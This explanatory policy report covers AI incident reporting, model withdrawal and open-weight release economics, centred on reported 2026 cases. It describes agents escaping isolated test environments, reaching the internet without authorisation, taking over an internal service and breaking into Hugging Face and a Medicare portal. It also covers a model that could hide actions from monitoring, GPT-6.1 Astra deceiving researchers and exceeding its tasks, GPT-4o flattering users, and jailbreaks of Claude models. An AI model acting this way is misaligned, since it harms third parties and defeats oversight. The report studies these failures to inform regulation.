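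## Incident reporting in practice: the OpenAI agent intrusions of 2026

A reporting law helps only if somebody notices that a model has caused harm and tells people who can act on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Hugging Face attack became public within days, but the Australian government didn't learn of the earlier intrusion into Services Australia for almost twelve weeks.

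### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

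| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
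| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publish theirs |

OpenAI could have intervened three times before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen it in May. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents three days later, when credentials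 in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. A less capable victim might have taken much longer to do so, and OpenAI would then have had no public announcement to compare with its own findings.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian intrusion began with a harmless request to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal after failing to get the data elsewhere. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

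Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts what happened next, drawing on documents the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and the public heard five days later.

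Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable. The portal held spending statistics, but an agent that breaks into a government server when it can't find an answer could do the same to a server whose data matter more.

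### Where the time went

We can divide the delay into three parts. Somebody has to detect the event, report it to those affected, and do something about it.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection by OpenAI | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to report | Same day to the victim, one day to the public | At least 29 days |
| Report to first protective action | Same day | 5 days |

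The Medicare figures are bounds because the documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August. The first two intervals total 83 days.

If OpenAI had been subject to a 15-day reporting deadline like California's, and the clock had started on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 27 August. Australia would then have heard 14 days earlier, after 69 days instead of 83. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard 26 days earlier. Even an immediate notice would have come only 29 days earlier, because the other 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion.

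Faster detection would have helped much more. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion within a week and then used all 15 days, Australia would have heard within 22 days. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look harder, since it can't be late in reporting something it hasn't found. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor.

The government was partly responsible for the last interval, since Services Australia took more than five days, including a weekend, to take the portal offline after receiving the email. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that measure, checking the inbox once a day is too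 slow. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

### Did anyone have to report?

California's law probably didn't require anyone to report either intrusion, because the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold and the Medicare intrusion did even less damage. The deception clause doesn't obviously apply either, because the Medicare agent got past the portal's restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The 15-day reporting deadline would therefore not have applied. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to California's emergency office, which would then have had to contact Australia.

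Australia had no such duty. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police hadn't opened a criminal investigation by November and said they had received no formal report of a crime (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

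Both intrusions would fit the wording the government's review proposed in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This wording describes what the model did and sets no minimum for damage. But the recommendation isn't yet law, and Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the planned rules.

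A definition based on behaviour can also produce too many reports. If a company reviewed a billion runs and found misaligned behaviour in one in a million, it would have 1,000 cases to report, most of them probably trivial. Legislators could require individual notices when an agent enters somebody else's system without permission, and periodic summaries of the rest.

### What makes a report useful

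The most useful report about the Hugging Face attack would have described an earlier near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service. But with a 15-day deadline, a report on the 5 July discovery would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

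If OpenAI had reported the observations from late May within 15 days, an authority would have known around 10 June that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, nine days before the Medicare intrusion and a month before the one at Hugging Face. The authority would still have had to recognise that the observations were important, which OpenAI's own leaders didn't.

Companies are more likely to report near misses if regulators can't use those reports against them. Australia's review recommends exploring "limited use" protection, which restricts how officials can use what a company tells them. A parliamentary committee's final report, published by early December, proposes barring regulators from basing penalties on information that a company had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators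 could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

American aviation has a similar arrangement for individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

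This kind of protection has opponents. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the heads of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The government's review also suggests considering an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. A company facing prosecution has a strong reason to say little. But if every disclosed failure went unpunished, a careless company could rely on reporting to avoid punishment instead of taking more care. Allowing independent investigations reduces this problem if officials can find evidence without the company's help.

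Incident reporting also requires people who can analyse the reports. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June, when a response could have done the most good.

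METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute had the relevant expertise but wasn't part of the first response. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

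Finally, reports have to reach other developers. This worked surprisingly well in 2026, even without a legal duty, and one public report led to the discovery of several incidents that nobody outside the companies knew about. Hugging Face's announcement of the attack helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI then began a wider review, partly because of that attack, and found the Medicare intrusion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents involving three of its models, as Clearwater (2026) notes. OpenAI also told the supplier of the compromised software about the flaws its agents had used, so that other customers could get a fix.

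### Noticing the harm, and surviving it

None of these discoveries required a forecast of what the models could do. Hugging Face stopped an attack by an unreleased model it had no way of knowing existed, and OpenAI could review old runs for behaviour it hadn't thought to look for at the time.

But the developer still has to collect the right records and have someone look at them. OpenAI didn't use the automated review system from its products during these tests. When it later applied the system to some of the ExploitGym runs, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had assumed that the isolated test environment would contain the agents, which was a forecast about their capabilities.

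Incident reporting also depends on the first harm being small enough to recover from. Both victims could repair the damage, and neither intrusion is known to have hurt anyone. A reporting system would have been much less useful if the first serious incident had disabled a hospital network. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, warned that it "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but more capable agents could plausibly do more damage the first time or hide it better.

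### What changed, and what came too late

OpenAI paused some training, stopped using ExploitGym, locked away the research model and restricted internet access from its test systems. It also centralised its incident response, which addresses the failure to pass on what one team had seen in May. By mid-September it had reportedly given itself six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation. At a parliamentary hearing in Australia on 6 October, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*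 (2026).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced plans for a law with a new regulator to enforce it. Developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government hasn't yet defined an incident, said what "rapidly" means or decided which companies the law will cover. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

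Critics object mainly to how long OpenAI took to act on what it knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia and had then written to a public mailbox. OpenAI has apologised for the intrusion and accepted that it should have responded better.

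The government also had reasons for secrecy. While the breach was confidential, Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. The government has released only the recommendations of its review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Other developers and governments can therefore read what Australia intends to do but not the findings behind it.

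## Monitoring and withdrawal after release: the GPT-4o rollback and later cases

Withdrawing a harmful model after release requires evidence of harm from its use, a person with the authority to act on that evidence, an earlier version to return to, and users who can tolerate the change. The developer has to arrange these things before a fault appears, but it doesn't have to predict what the model will do.

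### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 many people who used ChatGPT were talking to a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

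OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong with the GPT-4o update. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals into one score for each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

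Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal's weight is below two thirds, so a small adjustment near that point can change which answer the model learns to give.

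OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No reported obstacle | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Did not measure sycophancy in enough detail |
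| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

The measurements looked good, but OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". A larger trial with the same measurements would probably not have helped, because people often like being flattered.

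OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the update first reached users.

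The rollback was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million of them received seriously harmful encouragement before the rollback, that would be 500 people.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users, and said it would give testers' impressions more weight. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. The company admitted that it could not predict every issue. It had also paid too little attention to how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Better forecasts of the model's capabilities would not have prevented that mistake, because the change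 was in how people used it.

### Withdrawing a user instead of a model

Monitoring can also reveal that a few customers are misusing a model that works as intended for everyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless and pretended to work for a security company. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying victims, while other customers kept access to the model.

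Because the individual tasks looked innocent, investigators had to examine patterns across many requests. A developer can do this only if it stores what customers write. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this harmed its relations with customers. A hospital or law firm that has promised not to let outsiders store its files may be unable to use such a model.

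Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 10 of 10 million sessions are attacks, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. Staff would have to examine about 10,000 harmless sessions along with the 9 attacks. A second automated check could reduce that number, but somebody may still have to read private conversations before closing an account.

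### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch because the US government ordered it to restrict access. The company had released the model on 9 June 2026 along with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. The order, which arrived on 12 June, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

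Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower suspension next time but would require developers to collect more personal information.

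The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government feared such a jailbreak could give ordinary users the capabilities of Mythos.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, and replacing it with an older Claude would not have removed this ability either. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government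 had not set out its evidence in the order. But officials had to act before they could know whether the jailbreak was an isolated weakness or a sign of a larger one.

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Even cyber defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government let some US organisations use it again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter lifting the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that he also reserved the right to reconsider.

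Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it, so Anthropic can return to an earlier model for a single request without withdrawing the new one. The filter also blocks harmless programming work more often than before.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that withdrawing models for every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It has begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could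 find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. An agreed scale could make the next decision faster and more predictable, though companies that sell models should not be the only ones to write it.

### OpenAI's training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also stop work on a model before customers have it. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September it paused training again, for its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On Epoch's trend, general capability rises by less than half a point in that time.

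OpenAI used the time to test whether teams of AI agents could escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed, without internet access, on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

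In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A developer that can't see what its agents are doing may not know when to withdraw them.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, based on the Wall Street Journal's account, that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling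 users what work it had done.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a release. It was much easier than a withdrawal, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and nobody outside OpenAI had come to rely on its successor. OpenAI still gave up some sales and time in its competition with Anthropic. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI says the new model follows directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets, but this is weak evidence about whether it will stay within its authority when it works alone for hours.

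### What the European Commission can order

The Fable 5 case depended on an export-control law that governments don't normally use to recall software. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers designed for that purpose, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to take corrective measures, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

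The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq reports that some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe.

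Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. As of 9 November, she was calling formal investigations a possible next step, so the Commission was still some way from ordering a withdrawal.

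The Commission may also lack the power to act in some of the most serious cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and that some argue it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could lead to the first court disputes. Even if the Commission wins them, withdrawing a model from sale has no effect on one that a company uses only internally, so the Commission would have to rely on corrective measures.

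The European process is slower than the American order but gives a developer more chance to respond. Ten weeks passed between the first requests and the November questions, while Anthropic had to comply with the Commerce Department's order the day it arrived. Speed matters more when a model could do great damage within days, but if officials may have misunderstood the evidence, a careful procedure is more valuable.

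### Harm and dependence after withdrawal

Withdrawing a model from the developer's servers prevents further harm through them but doesn't repair harm already done. Someone who acted on ChatGPT's bad advice may still suffer the consequences, and a spy who stole files with Claude's help can keep them after losing the account. Rollback is therefore best suited to harms that begin small or build up slowly.

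Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on a model. OpenAI could easily reverse its April 2025 update because users had had it for only a few days. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people objected to losing the older model that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A business that has built its customer service around a model could face weeks of work if the model disappeared, and a hospital might have to delay treatment. Developers can reduce this disruption by keeping earlier versions available, and large customers can test a substitute before they need one. Otherwise, a company or regulator may hesitate to withdraw a popular model even when there is good evidence against it.

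None of these measures can reach stolen weights or open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

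## Publishing model weights: a release that cannot be reversed

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

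Economists have studied irreversible decisions under uncertainty for half a century, beginning with the development of wild land.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether society should develop a natural area now when it can't restore the area afterward and doesn't yet know how much people will value it in its natural state. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because society can still develop the area later if it preserves it now. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

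Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the simplest version, the choice is all or nothing, and the information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls the second assumption "independent learning".

Suppose a developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If the model is harmless, an open release brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, an open release brings 10 in the first period, before criminals have worked out how to exploit the model, and a loss of 60 in the second. The expected value of releasing it now is

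10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 10 + 8 − 12 = 6.

The developer could instead wait one period, learn whether the model is harmless, and release it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. It gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 12.

The developer could also offer the model from its own servers while it learns whether the model is dangerous. Suppose this brings only 7 in the first period, because some users can't send their data to another company or need to modify the model. If the developer then publishes the model if it is harmless, or switches it off if it is dangerous, the total is 7 + 8 = 15.

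Waiting is useful here only because the developer learns something. Without learning, a release in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so a developer who waited would do better not to release the model at all. Waiting would then be worth 0, while releasing at once would be worth 6. Hosting the model for one period and then shutting it down would still be worth 7, but only because the example assumes that a hosted model does no harm during that period.

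Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of the information in the whole decision. If the developer can only release or wait, its best result is 6 without learning and 8 with it, so the value of the information is only 2.

The best choice also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

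| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and learn | Serve and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.6 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| 30% | −1 | 7 | 14 |

Publishing the weights now is better than waiting if the probability of danger is below one in six, but it is better than hosting the model first only if that probability is below 5%. A developer who can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 30% can choose to host the model without resolving this. To publish immediately, it would need to be confident that the probability is below 5%.

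### How well the developer has to learn

Real tests can miss a danger. Suppose that one period of study exposes a dangerous model with probability q and never wrongly condemns a harmless one. Waiting and then releasing any model that passes is worth

8 − 12 × (1 − q).

This exceeds 6 only if q is above five sixths. If the tests catch half of all dangerous models, waiting is worth 2, and serving the model in the meantime brings the total to 9. A delay without good tests can therefore be worse than no delay, at least if the developer can't offer the model another way.

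Arrow and Fisher's assumption that learning doesn't depend on the decision also fits AI imperfectly, because people learn little about a model that sits unused. Testers and users of a hosted model can discover dangers while the company can still withdraw it. People can learn even more from an open release because outsiders can examine the weights, as AISI does for some of its safety research. They can use what they learn to improve defences and later models, but not to withdraw the released one.

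The Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with selected security partners during that time.

Z.ai acknowledges in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and made all the gains through later training. The company's own scores for the new model, given by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, rose only from 77.2 to 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, but from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them.

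Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Two months later, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organization's researchers showed that the model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so an attacker could study a fix to find a flaw that users' browsers still had. If the model had existed only on Z.ai's servers, the company could have added a filter or closed accounts. Because the weights were public, the practical remedy was for Mozilla to deliver its fixes faster.

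### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

A government could let developers publish what they like and make them pay for any damage. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this approach with safety rules set in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

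Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability over rules. One reason to prefer rules is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Another is that lawsuits may be rare. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model, and somebody else may have modified the model since its release.

Suppose that the developer in the example collects all the benefits itself. If the model does harm, there is a 50% chance of a successful lawsuit, and the company can pay only 20 of the loss of 60. Its expected payment for a dangerous model is then 10, so releasing the model now is worth

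10 + 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 16

to the developer. Serving it first is worth 15. The developer will publish the weights, although society would get 6 instead of 15. To change its mind, the expected payment for a dangerous model would have to be above 15, a quarter of the harm.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that using both regulation and liability is generally best. Regulators lack the perfect information they would need to reduce risk by the right amount, and liability fails because injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay in full. For open weights, the law could require certain tests before publication and still hold a careless developer liable. Officials would need some foresight to choose the tests, but liability would give the developer a reason to look for dangers that the officials hadn't considered.

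### Adopting a technology that might cause a disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a productive new technology that may also do great damage. In its model, many sectors can adopt the technology, and society learns about the risks over time. The paper finds that society should normally adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

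A period without a disaster is one source of such learning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is disaster-prone, and that a disaster-prone technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each month. After a year without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disaster-prone has fallen to about 7%, which makes wider use easier to justify.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. The two-period example shows the same effect. If all the second-period figures double, releasing now is worth 10 + 16 − 24 = 2, while waiting is worth 16. A more powerful technology makes the future benefit larger, and society can still have most of that benefit after a short delay. The possible loss also doubles, and society can't avoid it after an early release.

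The result depends on the damage growing with productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman justify this assumption by citing fears of misuse and existential risk, which would both be worse with more capable systems. If better models helped defenders so much that the damage stayed constant, faster growth would no longer favour delay in this way.

In the economic model, companies adopt the technology too fast when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but it generally doesn't produce the best outcome. A developer can limit what a hosted AI model does in a risky field and leave other uses alone, but it can't enforce such limits on downloaded weights. Governments can still regulate the banks and hospitals that use an open model, but criminals won't follow those rules.

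Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, describes Acemoglu and Lensman's argument as a precautionary motive for delay. That motive is weaker if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology, because slower adoption then means slower learning. Even so, it matters whether people can reverse adoption once they have learned about the harms.

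The economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich have studied more generally whether the prospect of learning justifies more precaution today. It doesn't always when people choose how much risk to take. For example, suppose hospitals will learn next year which of ten kinds of attack a new model makes easier, and can then spend their whole security budget on that one. A government that expects this may sensibly accept more risk now than if the hospitals had to divide their money among all ten.

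*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for early restraint holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It holds if information becomes more valuable the more flexibility people keep, but fails if people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later. A single model's weights are either public or not, which makes release close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Arrow and Fisher's simple case fits open release fairly well.

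### How far open models trail

In practice, the time available for learning depends partly on what other developers have published. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. The two figures fit together poorly, because 8 points correspond to nearly seven months on Epoch's longer-term trend. The lag therefore depends on how one measures it, and cyber tests give somewhat different results:

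| Measure | Open-weight model | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Epoch's index of cyber capability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

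AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to people with little security experience and others to experts. The simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the evidence from such simulations weaker because it has fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

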